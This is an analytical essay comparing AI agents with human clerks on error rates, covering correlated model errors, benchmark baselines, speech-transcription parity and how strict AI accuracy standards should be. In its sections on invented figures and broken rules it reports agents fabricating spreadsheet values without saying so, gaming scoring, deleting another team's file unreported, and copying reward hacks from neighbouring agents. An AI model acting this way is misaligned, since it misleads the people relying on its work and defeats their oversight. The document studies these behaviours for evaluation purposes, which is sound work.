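Suppose a company makes 10,000 payments and expects 30 of them to be wrong. Each payment could have an independent 0.3% chance of going wrong, or there could be a 1% chance that a single fault, such as a misread date format, spoils 3,000 payments at once.

| | Independent errors | One shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| Average number wrong | 30 | 30 |
| Standard deviation | about 5.5 | about 300 |
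| What usually happens | 19 to 41 wrong | None wrong |
| What happens one time in 100 | A few more or fewer than usual | 3,000 wrong |

The standard deviation measures how far results typically are from the average. For independent errors it is √(10,000 × 0.003 × 0.997), and for the shared fault it is 3,000 × √(0.01 × 0.99).

A trial period is much better at revealing independent errors than shared faults. A company that tries out an agent with the shared fault on 20 batches of 10,000 payments has an 82% chance of seeing no errors. Once the fault occurs, though, checking ten payments from the bad batch will find at least one wrong payment 97% of the time, and correcting the cause fixes all 3,000. The same check finds an independent error only about 3% of the time. Checking a few payments in every batch before the money is sent therefore protects well against shared faults but does little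 to catch independent errors.

Offices staffed by people can have either pattern. One faulty procedure probably caused New Jersey's food-assistance error rate to jump to 36% in 2023. But a bad instruction in one office usually affects only that office, while thousands of companies may use the same AI model. Suppose 100 companies each make 10,000 payments, and each company has a 1% chance of a fault that makes 3,000 of its payments wrong. If the faults are independent, about one company will have 3,000 wrong payments. If all the companies use one agent and the fault affects every copy, there is a 1% chance that it causes 300,000 wrong payments and a 99% chance that it causes none.

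Using different models reduces this risk only partly, because models often make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the three wrong answers. In a second collection, with 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Errors were more alike between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models from different companies. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong, although neither company had disclosed a connection.

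This matters to an employer who wants one model to check another. The chance that both are wrong about the same item depends on their error rates, p₁ and p₂, and on the correlation between their errors, ρ:

P(both wrong) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested 15 models on true and false statements, reading each model's verdict from its internal activity. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.36 for models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families. If two models are each wrong on 10% of items, both are wrong on 1% of items when their errors are independent, 3.3% when the correlation is 0.26, and 4.2% when it is 0.36.

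Pairing models from different families made almost no difference to how often both accepted the same false statement. The share fell from 9.8% to 8.9% under one way of reading the verdicts and rose from 8.4% to 8.9% under another. Accuracy varied so much between models that it mattered more than family, so an employer choosing a checker should probably consider a model's accuracy before its maker. Adding more checkers may not help much either. Gorbett and colleagues cite a finding that a panel of nine leading models is worth only about two independent votes.

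People also tend to make the same errors as each other. Applying the same formula to the pooled error rates for single entry (0.29%) and double entry (0.14%) gives a correlation of about 0.48 between two typists' errors, higher than the correlation for the models. This is probably an overestimate, because some of the errors in double entry come from the person who resolves the differences. The two rates also come from different sets of studies.

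The questions in Humanity's First Exam provide a cleaner measurement of whether people make mistakes on the same questions. Kelly and colleagues had four people independently answer each of 315 candidate questions, and the people were right 80.3% of the time. If their errors had been independent and every question equally hard, all four would have been right on 42% of the questions. The actual figure was 50.5%, so the errors were somewhat concentrated on particular questions. For example, three of the four people made a mistake when listing the capital letters in a sentence. A reviewer attributed nearly all the errors to the people rather than the questions, but a later audit removed many questions as ambiguous or otherwise faulty, so bad wording may explain some of the overlap.

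People and models seem to do badly on different kinds of questions. In the same study, models did worst on pictures, where people did best, and people did worst on rule-following, arithmetic and logic. Across 19 narrower categories, the correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64. Kelly and colleagues chose questions that at least one model had answered incorrectly, so the pattern may be weaker in ordinary work. It is still a reason to expect that a person checking an agent's reading of a blurred invoice will catch errors that a second model would miss.

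### Invented figures

A clerk who can't read a receipt will usually ask someone about it or leave the field blank, but some AI agents have filled in a plausible number without telling anyone.

Wang, Shao and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon and Stanford compared agents with people in *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025), using 16 office tasks such as checking attendance records and writing a report from company accounts. They hired three qualified freelancers for each task and recorded their screens, keystrokes and mouse clicks, then gave the same tasks to four agents. The agents took 88% less time, but their success rates were 32.5% to 49.5% lower than those of the freelancers.

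One task was to copy figures from pictures of bills into a spreadsheet. An agent that couldn't read the pictures made up the figures and delivered a normal-looking spreadsheet, without mentioning the problem in its output or its written reasoning. In another task, an agent struggled to extract numbers from company reports the user had supplied, so it used reports it found on the web instead. This probably did little harm because the reports were public, but the same substitution would be much worse with a company's private contracts.

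Wang and colleagues suggest that training may encourage this behaviour by rewarding a model for a finished file without checking how the model produced it. When they gave the agent a record of how a person had handled the bills, it went through the bills one at a time and filled in the spreadsheet correctly. The agent could therefore read the bills, so the invention came partly from a poor method.

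Freelancers went back to the instructions during long tasks, and proficient ones often opened a file halfway through to check it. People using ordinary office software also see each figure as they enter it, while the agents wrote programs for nearly everything and could produce a whole spreadsheet without looking at it. About a quarter of the freelancers' recorded workflows involved AI tools, so the comparison isn't entirely between people and AI.

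The agents in this study ran on models from 2025 or earlier. Newer models read pictures much better, but pictures remain a weakness. Kelly and colleagues attribute 73% of wrong answers on their short questions to errors of visual perception. Neither study gives a rate for invented content in clerical work, and there is also no rate for the case in which models made up transactions to balance a company's books.

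People also make things up, sometimes without noticing. In Humanity's First Exam, one question was about an event that never happened, and three of the four people answered with the name of a real treaty. In 8% of their wrong answers, models similarly accepted a false premise or gave the standard solution to a well-known puzzle whose wording had changed. This resembles the strong-habit slips that Reason describes.

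An invented figure is harder to catch than a missing one, because a blank cell prompts someone to ask about it. A simple way to test both clerks and agents would be to include a few illegible receipts and count how often the worker reports the problem. Ordinary test sets are likely to miss this behaviour, because every item in them needs a reference answer.

### Warning signs

Managers can often guess when a person is about to make errors. In *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, Schneier and Sanders (2025) argue that human errors cluster at the edges of what someone knows, increase with tiredness and distraction, and often come with an admission of ignorance. Offices have built their checks around these patterns. Schneier and Sanders write that AI errors come at seemingly random times, and that a model's answers sound just as confident when they are wrong as when they are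 right. They add that some AI quirks are more human than they look. For example, rewording a question changes a model's answer, just as it changes the results of an opinion poll.

Later evidence supports part of the claim about randomness. Kelly and colleagues found that a model's failure on one question only weakly predicted its failure on a close variant, which makes AI errors look random. But the errors were far from random across models. In one group of four variants, 15 of the 18 models failed the same one, giving 78 wrong answers out of 108, while the other three variants together produced only 11. A person reading all four would probably not have guessed which one most models would fail.

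Schneier and Sanders may overestimate how readily people admit ignorance when they make errors. The students who built spreadsheets alone in Panko's experiment greatly underestimated their own chance of an error. An accounts clerk who types £12,500 for £1,250 doesn't say "I don't know". People are more likely to admit ignorance when they lack knowledge than when they slip, and many clerical errors are slips.

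A manager can also look for signs of likely error that don't depend on the clerk's own judgment. In the Tamil Nadu survey, the records from the district with the most errors were the slowest to enter. The number of actions an agent takes may be a similar sign, since Rabanser and colleagues found that Gemini models and many Claude models took more actions on harder tasks. Someone would have to test whether an unusually long run means a higher risk of error in ordinary bookkeeping.

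An agent can also be asked how confident it is. Rabanser and colleagues did this after every task and scored the answers in two ways:

- **Calibration** is whether stated confidence matches the success rate. If an agent is 80% confident about a group of tasks, it should succeed on about 80% of them.
- **Discrimination** is whether the agent is more confident about the tasks it got right than about those it got wrong.

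An office needs discrimination, meaning lower confidence on wrong answers than on right ones, more than it needs calibration. An agent that gets 2% of invoices wrong and gives its confidence as 98% on every one is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help a checker choose which invoices to open. Calibration has improved noticeably in recent models. Discrimination has generally improved on the airline tasks but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models tested did worse than older ones.

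Models also differ in how often they express doubt without being asked. An AI judge in the study by Kelly and colleagues found doubts or alternative answers in 39% of the failed cases it examined from Anthropic's models, 14% of those from Google's and 7% of those from OpenAI's. The study didn't count doubts in correct answers, and if Anthropic's models express doubt just as often when they are right, their doubts don't help in finding errors.

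Schneier and Sanders suggest asking a model the same question several times in slightly different ways and treating disagreement between the answers as a warning sign. A clerk would soon lose patience with being questioned this way. The method works only for errors that a model makes on some attempts but not others. On average, about half of the shortfall that Kelly and colleagues measured came from questions that a model got wrong on all six attempts, and six matching wrong answers would look reassuring.

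### Broken rules

Violations, in Reason's sense, are deliberate. Researchers can ask a clerk about intent, but they have to infer an agent's intent from its actions and written reasoning. Many AI researchers therefore use "violation" more loosely. On the airline tasks, Rabanser and colleagues had an AI judge look for four kinds: unauthorized changes, wrong amounts, skipped identity checks, and giving in to customers who tried to get around the airline's policy. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common kind for every model, though the newest models had far fewer violations overall. Most wrong refunds are presumably slips or mistakes, so they are better evidence of an agent's skill at arithmetic than of its respect for rules.

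Tests of cheating come closer to Reason's meaning. In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a test of how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes 25 scenarios in 11 simulated workplaces, with each variant run five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring, meeting a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up shared storage deleted a large file that another team was using and finished without reporting the deletion.

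| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

(The rates for Claude, Grok and Gemini 3.8 Flash are as reported in InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).)

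The rates vary so widely that no single figure describes how often AI agents cheat. Each rate is also an average over the 25 scenarios. An agent could reach 0.8% by cheating in a fifth of the runs of one scenario and never in the others, which would matter a great deal to a company whose work resembled that scenario. Cheating also occurs outside Gray Swan's scenarios. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, reports it in every one of the institute's capability tests.

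Cheating can also spread among agents that see one another's work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents on tasks whose automatic checks they could fool. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labelled as rejected. If a company runs many agents from a shared record, one agent's shortcut could therefore become a common fault, like the one that spoiled 3,000 payments. People pick up shortcuts from colleagues too, but probably less quickly.

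The 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2 has almost nothing in common with the 5% figure from the best-known survey of employee fraud, though the numbers are close. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, a professional body, runs the survey by asking its members to describe cases they have investigated. The 5% is the members' estimate, in the 2024 edition, of the share of revenue that a typical organization loses to fraud each year.

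The 5% is a share of money, based on the investigators' opinion rather than measurement, whereas the 4.1% is a share of test runs. The survey covers only cases that were discovered, while Gray Swan can inspect everything an agent does in its test. Fraud involves taking something for personal gain, but an agent that cheats usually just gets its task marked as finished. The survey also doesn't count the times employees could have stolen but didn't.

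Counting fraud per worker or per invoice can change the comparison. Suppose 50 clerks each enter 10,000 invoices a year, and one of them pays 12 fake invoices to a friend's company. The fraud rate is 2% of clerks but only 0.0024% of invoices. Now suppose an agent enters the same number of invoices, one in 1,000 is as tempting as Gray Swan's scenarios, and the agent cheats on 4.1% of those. It will cheat on about 0.004% of all invoices, or 20 a year. If it cheats by skipping checks on genuine bills, the company will probably lose less money than it does to the dishonest clerk.

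A better human counterpart to agent cheating is a clerk paying a genuine bill without the manager's approval, which auditors' compliance tests can catch. A company could run the same test on payments prepared by clerks and by an agent, so that the two rates would at least have the same unit. The test should also include some awkward cases, such as an urgent bill that arrives while the manager is on holiday, because clerks and agents have little reason to break the rules on an ordinary invoice.

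## Which human baseline answers which question

A company that compares an agent with people on the same payments has to decide which people to test. It could pick members of the public, temps on their first day, its own accounts clerks, or a senior accountant who has plenty of time. It could also measure the whole department's output after checks. The agent may well do better than some of these and worse than others.

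| Baseline | Question it answers | Example from office work |
|---|---|---|
| A typical adult | How does the agent's general ability compare with most people's? | No representative figure seems to exist |
| A newcomer to the task | Would an agent do better than someone who has just started? | Students new to the software, who completed 72% of OSWorld's tasks |
| The worker who does the job now | Would errors increase if an agent took over this person's step? | Single entry, with 0.29% of fields wrong |
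| An expert with ample time | How accurate could the work be? | The accountants who wrote Mercor's tasks, whom nobody scored |
| The whole office process, with its checks | Would more errors reach customers if an agent replaced everyone involved? | Double entry, with 0.14% of fields wrong |

Some human figures don't fit neatly into one row. The 12 people in the Digits study knew bookkeeping but not the businesses, so they were partly newcomers.

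### One agent, several verdicts

Suppose an agent types values from paper forms into a database and gets 0.2% of fields wrong. Its error rate is lower than that of one clerk working alone (0.29%) but higher than that of double entry (0.14%). If errors are independent, then out of 1,000 invoices with twenty fields each, about 39 would contain at least one error with the agent, 56 with the lone clerk and 28 with double entry. Switching to the agent would therefore reduce errors at a company where one clerk enters each form and increase them at a company that uses double entry.

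The agent's win over single entry is more certain than its loss to double entry. The 95% confidence interval for single entry starts at 0.24%, above the agent's rate, but the interval for double entry extends up to 0.20%. Both human error rates are averages over many offices, so a particular company's own rate could reverse either result.

Comparing the agent's 0.2% with the 6.57% for record abstraction would be misleading. It would make the agent look 33 times as accurate as a nurse who reads charts, when the agent only had to copy values from labelled boxes. If the agent's job were to read the chart and fill in the database, the matching human process would be abstraction followed by typing. Assuming independent errors, that process would get about 6.8% of fields wrong with single entry and 6.7% with double entry, so the choice of typing method hardly matters. The agent's score on printed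 forms is a poor guide to how well it would do that job.

A company might also keep one typist and have the agent do the second typing. None of these rates would then give the pair's error rate, which depends on how often the agent and the typist make the same error, so the company would have to test them together.

### "Human parity" in speech transcription

Typing up recordings is clerical work too, and in 2016 and 2017 Microsoft and IBM disagreed about whether software could do it as well as people. Both tested on the same two sets of recorded American phone calls: Switchboard, in which strangers discuss an assigned topic, and CallHome, in which friends and relatives chat. Both measured the word error rate, the number of words wrongly added, left out or replaced, divided by the number of words in a reference transcript.

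Researchers had long cited a human error rate of 4% for transcribing recorded phone calls. *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* (Xiong, Droppo and colleagues, 2016) reports that the only source for this figure was a "personal communication". To get a better one, Microsoft added its test recordings to the weekly workload of a transcription company it already used, without telling the transcribers. One person typed each recording, and a second listened and made corrections. Both heard the same short clips as Microsoft's software, each from one side of the call. The software made slightly fewer errors, and Microsoft announced that the software had reached human parity.

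Saon, Kurata and colleagues at IBM (2017) thought the human error rates looked high. For *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines*, they had a transcription company choose three people with good records and teach them the conventions of the reference transcripts. The three worked independently and spent 12 to 14 minutes on each minute of audio, and a senior transcriber checked their work.

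| | Switchboard | CallHome |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's transcribers | 5.9% | 11.3% |
| Microsoft's software, 2016 | 5.8% | 11.0% |
| IBM's best transcriber, after checking | 5.1% | 6.8% |
| IBM's software, 2017 | 5.5% | 10.3% |

On both sets of calls, IBM's software was more accurate than Microsoft's human transcribers but less accurate than IBM's transcribers. IBM therefore concluded that its software had not reached human parity, although it was more accurate than the software for which Microsoft had claimed parity.

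Microsoft measured the workers who do the job now, with their usual check, while IBM measured something closer to what experts can do with ample time. Both baselines are reasonable, but IBM picked its best transcriber by their score on the test itself, so the same person would probably do slightly worse on new recordings. On Switchboard, IBM's software beat two of the three transcribers before a senior colleague checked their work, and one of the three afterwards.

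The check removed only 1% to 10% of the measured errors, a far smaller share than inspectors find in spreadsheets. One likely reason is that many of the "errors" were mumbled words that careful listeners hear differently.

In *Comparing Human and Machine Errors in Conversational Speech Transcription*, Stolcke and Droppo (2017) suggest that IBM's transcribers did so much better on CallHome because they could listen to the entire conversation. They add that transcribers could improve further if more of them worked on each recording or discussed their disagreements, and ask where to draw the line on human effort. By August 2017, Microsoft's software had reached an error rate of 5.1% on Switchboard, the same as IBM's best transcriber. In *The Microsoft 2017 Conversational Speech Recognition System*, Xiong, Wu and colleagues (2017) describe human performance as a range that depends on effort.

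Later researchers found that measured human error rates depended as much on the scoring as on the transcribers. Mansfield, Ng and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Parity of Human vs. Machine Conversational Speech Transcription*, rescored the transcripts from Microsoft's experiment under slightly different rules. The human error rates were 7.0% and 14.0%, and the software's were 6.9% and 12.9%. The researchers couldn't reproduce the original figures because Microsoft hadn't described in detail how it cleaned up the text. Even when error rates were similar, people more often left words out, while the software more often replaced them with wrong ones.

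The reference transcripts had faults as well. For *Toward Zero Oracle Word Error Rate on the Switchboard Benchmark*, Faria, Janin and colleagues (2022) had a linguist correct them and relaxed some of the scoring rules. Most of the corrections undid an automatic step that had expanded every contraction, such as "I'm" into "I am". These changes alone cut a newer IBM system's error rate from the published 4.3% to 2.3%, so almost half of its recorded errors had come from the transcripts and scoring rules.

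Faria and colleagues also bought transcripts of the same calls from commercial services.

| Service | Words wrong | Price per minute |
|---|---|---|
| TranscribeMe (people), "verbatim" | 4.3% | $2.75 |
| Microsoft (software) | 4.5% | $0.03 |
| Rev (people) | 4.8% | $1.25 |
| cielo24 (people) | 11.7% | $2.00 |
| TranscribeMe (people), "first draft" | 13.0% | $0.79 |

TranscribeMe sold both the best and the worst human transcripts, so even "professional transcribers at TranscribeMe" would be too vague a baseline. The two worst transcripts didn't label the speakers, which made them harder to score and may have added some errors. In all four human transcripts, about 97% of the typed words were correct, but the two worst left out many more words. A customer who doesn't need every "um" and false start might find the first draft nearly as good.

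*Human and Automatic Speech Recognition Performance on German Oral History Interviews* (2022) notes that people sometimes took the human figures from this dispute, 5.1% to 5.9%, for a general human error rate rather than one for the recordings they came from. An older estimate for newspaper text read aloud is about 1%. *Quantification of stylistic differences in human- and ASR-produced transcripts* (2024) found that four human transcripts of the same African American English speech differed from one another by 10% to 20%, probably in large part because of style. *Measuring the Accuracy of Automatic Speech Recognition Solutions* (Kuhn, Kersken and colleagues, 2024) describes a mismatch between claims of human parity and the serious problems that deaf and hard-of-hearing people report with automatic captions.

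### Conditions for a fair comparison

To compare the skill of a person and an agent, a tester should give both the same information, tools, time and incentives, and score both by the same rules in the same unit. *On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines* (2025) distinguishes performance, which is how well someone does on a test, from competence, which is what they are able to do. The people who lost marks in UI-CUBE for badly formatted JSON, for example, may have been competent at the office work.

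Whether an AI model beats people can depend on how the people were tested. For *HumanVQA*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 153 people questions about pictures. Online participants answered 66.9% correctly when they saw each picture for 80 milliseconds and read the question afterwards. They answered 81.0% correctly when they read the question first and could look for as long as they liked. Of the 20 AI models tested on the same questions, 13 beat people in the first condition, but only 6 beat people in the second.

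Missing tools can also lower human scores. One set of questions in the study is about small details in large pictures. The published human score on these questions is 98.95%, but the study's participants averaged 60.6% even with unlimited time. They couldn't zoom in on the fixed-size pictures, so some details may have been too small to see.

Office tests can also put people under more time pressure than agents. In *CoworkerBench* (2026), professionals took an agent's place in a simulated company whose clock ran eight times faster than real time. Each agent turn used a fixed amount of simulated time, however much the agent read. The researchers acknowledge that this favours the agents.

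Incentives are harder to equalize, because an agent doesn't get bored or worry about its job. Microsoft's transcribers thought they were doing ordinary work, while IBM's transcription company knew about the experiment and took an active part in it. A clerk who knows the company is testing a possible replacement might take unusual care or make little effort. An employer's best human baseline probably comes from routine work that staff did before anyone mentioned a comparison.

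Scoring people and agents by the same rules doesn't help if the rules are bad. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) points out that 38% of the airline tasks in τ-bench are deliberately impossible, and that the scoring counts them as successes if the database stays unchanged. An agent that did nothing, or a clerk who ignored every customer, would score 38%, more than the 35% for an agent based on GPT-4o. Testers could catch this kind of fault by always including a do-nothing baseline.

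Errors in the reference answer can also make a machine look closer to human accuracy than it is. *A large-scale corpus of religious radio broadcast transcripts from webstream recordings* (2026) reports that software differed from a human transcript on 5.14% of words, while two human transcripts differed from each other on 2.57%, and calls the gap modest. But if the two people were equally accurate and rarely made the same error, each was wrong on about 1.3% of words. The software's 5.14% includes the errors in the human transcript, so the software's own error rate would be about 3.9%. That is roughly three times one person's rate, though the published figures suggest twice.

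The number of people matters more than the number of items, because error rates differ so much from one person to another. If m people each enter n fields, with an average error rate p, and their individual rates have a standard deviation s, the standard error of the average is

√(s²/m + p(1 − p)/(mn)).

Suppose the average is 0.29% and individual rates vary by 0.2 percentage points. If four clerks enter 10,000 fields each, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 0.09% to 0.49%. More fields per clerk would barely narrow it. If 25 clerks split the 40,000 fields instead, the interval is about 0.20% to 0.38%. An agent with an error rate of 0.2% would still fall just inside it, so the test couldn't show that the agent was more accurate than the clerks.

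Few agent tests use close to 25 people. Srivastava and colleagues used two people per task, though they sensibly excluded anyone who had written the task. Since the scores of people and agents were strongly correlated across tasks (0.81), the results can show roughly which tasks are hard, but not whether people or agents are better.

### When equal conditions mislead

Testing clerks and AI agents under equal conditions is right for comparing skill, but an employer usually wants to know how each will perform in the office. The regular clerk knows that the paper supplier has changed its name, that one customer always pays in two parts, and whom to ask about everything else. A test that removes this knowledge for the sake of fairness doesn't measure how well the clerk does the actual job.

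A tie between a clerk and an agent in a test can be a poor guide to how they compare in the office. Suppose each processes 1,000 invoices, 100 of which depend on knowing the supplier's history. In a test without that history, each gets 50 of those 100 and 18 of the other 900 wrong, so they tie at an error rate of 6.8%. In the office, the clerk remembers the suppliers and gets only 5 of the 100 wrong, which lowers the clerk's rate to 2.3%. The agent's rate stays at 6.8% if the company doesn't give it the past records. If it has the records and gets 10 of the 100 wrong, its rate falls to 2.8%, still higher than the clerk's.

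When a company is deciding whether to replace a clerk with an agent, it should test each under the conditions they would have in practice. The clerk should have the usual files and colleagues, and the agent should have whatever records, tools and permissions the company intends to give it. These conditions may be quite unequal, but the same differences would exist on the job.

CoworkerBench suggests that knowing the company would matter a lot. Agents passed 92.8% of the technical checks but only 69.7% of the organizational ones, which cover things like who has to agree to a decision. In one task, an agent rebuilt an advertising schedule correctly but offered a replacement slot to the advertiser before the sales manager had approved it. An experienced employee would probably know to wait. The professionals who did the same tasks were new to the company, so their results can't show how much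 that experience would help.

### How often researchers and companies measure people

Kang and colleagues audited 101 papers that introduced tests for vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures. Only 49 included a human baseline, and 28 of those didn't say how many people were tested. Only one paper gave a time limit, and only one gave the screen resolution. Without these details, readers can't tell whether the human studies were done carefully.

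Tests of agents have similar gaps. Zhu and colleagues drew up a checklist for agent tests and applied it to ten popular ones, including OSWorld and τ-bench. None of the ten met every item in the checklist's reporting section, which includes statistical significance and suitable baselines.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for chemistry and biology tests, calls for AI developers to publish statistics on human performance and any differences between the human test and the AI test. Developers without a human baseline should explain why and provide some other way to interpret the score. The same rules would work well for office tasks.

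*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind, proposes a human baseline for general ability. The researchers would test a demographically representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school, using the same instructions, answer format and tools as the AI system. They would report the share of people the system outperforms on each of ten abilities, such as memory, attention and reasoning. This would be much better than testing whichever students are available. But an agent that reasons better than 90% of adults may still be worse at invoices than an accounts clerk who has practised on thousands of them. Burnell and colleagues call it absolutely critical to test a system on the actual work before deploying it.

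Many companies that use agents don't seem to make this comparison. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026) surveyed people who had built agents that were in use or on trial in 2025. Only 39% compared their agent with an alternative such as existing software or a person, and 26% said no meaningful baseline existed. Among those who had evaluated an alternative, 83% preferred the agent. That figure probably makes agents look better than they are, because the survey left out projects that never reached a trial. The teams interviewed for the paper commonly measured time saved, which doesn't show whether errors increased.

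Some of these comparisons are hard to make. One agent in the study took over human-resources work that had been split between staff and several pieces of software, so there was no single worker to compare it with. The right baseline would have been the error rate of the whole process. The company could have measured this by sampling finished cases and counting the errors, but only before the agent took over.

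## Whether matching the human error rate is enough

Suppose a company has chosen the right human baseline, and careful testing shows that its agent gets the same share of payments wrong as the accounts department. People still disagree about whether the agent should take over. Some think equal accuracy is enough, and others want machines to do much better than people. A third group thinks the question can't be settled without knowing what the errors cost.

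### Equal accuracy for less money

The case for parity is that the company and its suppliers have for years trusted clerks with this error rate to handle the company's payments. If an agent does the work equally well for less, turning it down costs money and prevents no errors. It may also harm other people. When an office lacks staff, applicants wait longer for their benefits and patients wait longer for their scans, and error rates don't measure these delays.

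Lenskjold, Nybing and colleagues (2023), in *Should artificial intelligence have lower acceptable error rates than humans?*, conclude that AI doesn't necessarily need a lower error rate than people, if it maintains reasonable standards and helps departments that are short of staff. Their hospital department in Copenhagen had started using AI to diagnose knee osteoarthritis from X-rays, and it misdiagnosed the first patient. They then asked their colleagues what error rates they would accept from people and from AI in this job. The average answer from 44 staff was 11.3% for people and 6.8% for AI. Earlier research had found error rates of 10% to 14% for people and 13% for this algorithm, so the algorithm was about as accurate as people but made nearly twice as many errors as the staff would accept from AI.

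The main problem with parity is that errors can do very different amounts of harm even when they are equally frequent. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of two file-management agents that both succeed on 80% of tasks. When they fail, the first misnames a folder, while the second permanently deletes shared documents.

A defender of parity can reply that companies also hire clerks without studying what kinds of error they make. This is a fair point about low-stakes, reversible work, such as choosing an expense category for an office lunch, but it is less convincing for payments. A new clerk usually starts under supervision and works slowly, while an agent can process thousands of payments before anyone has learned what it tends to get wrong.

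### A higher standard for machines

Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, wants self-driving cars to be perhaps ten times safer than the average driver before regulators approve them, according to Science News' *When it comes to self-driving cars, what's safe enough?* Simulations leave out strange events that nobody thought of, so he wants a large margin in case the car is less safe than it looked. The same reasoning applies to an agent that a company has tested only on ordinary invoices.

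A machine can also repeat one fault across thousands of items, as with the misread date format that spoiled 3,000 payments. In interviews for *Women's perceptions and attitudes towards the use of AI in mammography*, Swedish women were much readier to forgive a radiologist than an AI system for missing a cancer. Two of them pointed out that an AI system's errors are systematic, whereas one radiologist can miss only a few cases in a day.

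The other argument is that no employee is responsible for an agent's error, and the agent has no job or reputation to lose, as a clerk does. But this seems weaker than the argument about repeated faults, because sacking a clerk doesn't recover the money. Responsibility is useful mainly because it makes people careful, and a company can get some of that benefit by making a named manager responsible for the agent's payments.

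A stricter standard keeps the existing human process going even when that process is worse. The best-known version of this objection comes from *The Enemy of Good*, a 2017 report on self-driving cars by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND, a US research institute. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes their model, which they ran on 500 possible futures. In one example, Americans can buy cars that are 10% safer than the average driver from 2020, and the cars are about 90% safer by 2035. In another, regulators wait for nearly perfect cars, which arrive in 2040. By 2070, the early cars save an estimated 1.1 million lives and the late ones 580,000. Waiting did not save more lives over the long term in any of the 500 futures.

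Suppose a company's clerks make 30 errors in every 10,000 payments and an agent makes 20. The company processes 10,000 payments a month and keeps using clerks until it can get an agent that makes only three errors. If that takes three years, the company will have made 360 more errors than it would have with the first agent.

The objection has some limits. Kalra and Groves assume that cars get safer by driving more miles, so early use speeds up the improvement. An office agent improves mostly when its developer releases a better model, which will happen whether or not this company uses the current one. The argument also depends on knowing that the agent really makes 20 errors and not 40, and this uncertainty is exactly what Koopman's margin is for. Kalra herself warned that a crash could provoke a backlash that halts the industry, and thought the right answer was probably between "just better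 than average" and "nearly perfect". (RAND discloses that her husband co-founded a self-driving vehicle company, and states that he had no influence on the research.)

A sensible compromise might be to demand a large margin at first and reduce it as evidence accumulates. Offices can do this more easily than car makers, because an agent can prepare payments for months while a clerk still approves each one.

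### How much safer people want machines to be

When researchers ask directly, people usually want machines to be much safer than humans. ASIS International's *Risks of the New Ride* describes a survey whose respondents thought self-driving cars should be four to five times as safe as conventional ones. This surprised the researcher, because some regulators had suggested that twice as safe would be enough.

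*How safe is safe enough?* (Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2021) reports that only 11% of a representative sample of 1,745 Americans would ride in a self-driving car that was 10% safer than the average driver. One reason is that people overrate their own driving. The median respondent thought that 66% of accidents would disappear if everyone drove as they did, so a car slightly safer than average seemed less safe than driving themselves.

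Overconfidence in their own driving only partly explains why people hold self-driving cars to a higher standard. In a later experiment with 1,925 people, participants on average wanted a self-driving car to be safer than 79% of drivers, but a human driver to be safer than only 68%. The researchers told half of the participants that most people overrate their own driving. Those participants then rated themselves lower and demanded less of human drivers, but they demanded about as much of self-driving cars as before.

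Managers may make a similar mistake about their own offices. Panko's spreadsheet builders greatly underestimated how many errors they made, and a manager who believes the accounts department rarely makes errors will reject an agent that makes fewer.

Most clinicians in *A survey of clinicians on the use of artificial intelligence* also wanted AI to outperform the average specialist. The share was 64.1% for AI that screens for disease and 80.1% for AI that advises specialists on a diagnosis. The higher figure for advice is puzzling, because a specialist still makes the decision and could correct the AI. Perhaps the clinicians suspected that specialists would defer to it.

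How much accuracy matters to people also depends on what they use AI for. Besanson and Todeschini (2026), in *Accuracy Standards for AI at Work vs. Personal Life*, surveyed people in four English-speaking countries. Of the 170 who answered both questions about accuracy, 67% called it very or extremely important in AI tools for work, and 33% in tools for personal life. The gap between the two figures is more informative than either figure alone, because nearly everyone will agree that accuracy is important when they don't have to give anything up for it.

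Studies that make people choose between imperfect systems are probably a better guide to what they would accept. In Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt's *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026), 1,919 American job seekers each made eight choices between two hiring systems. The systems varied in who made the decision, how many qualified applicants they wrongly rejected, and whether applicants could appeal, among other things. Cutting wrongful rejections from 30% to 10% raised the chance that someone chose a system by 28.5 percentage points, and involving a human raised it by about as much, 27.2 points. The right to appeal raised it by 15.6 points, and this effect was no larger when the system made more errors. People therefore seem to want an appeal partly for its own sake, and a lower error rate wouldn't fully make up for losing it.

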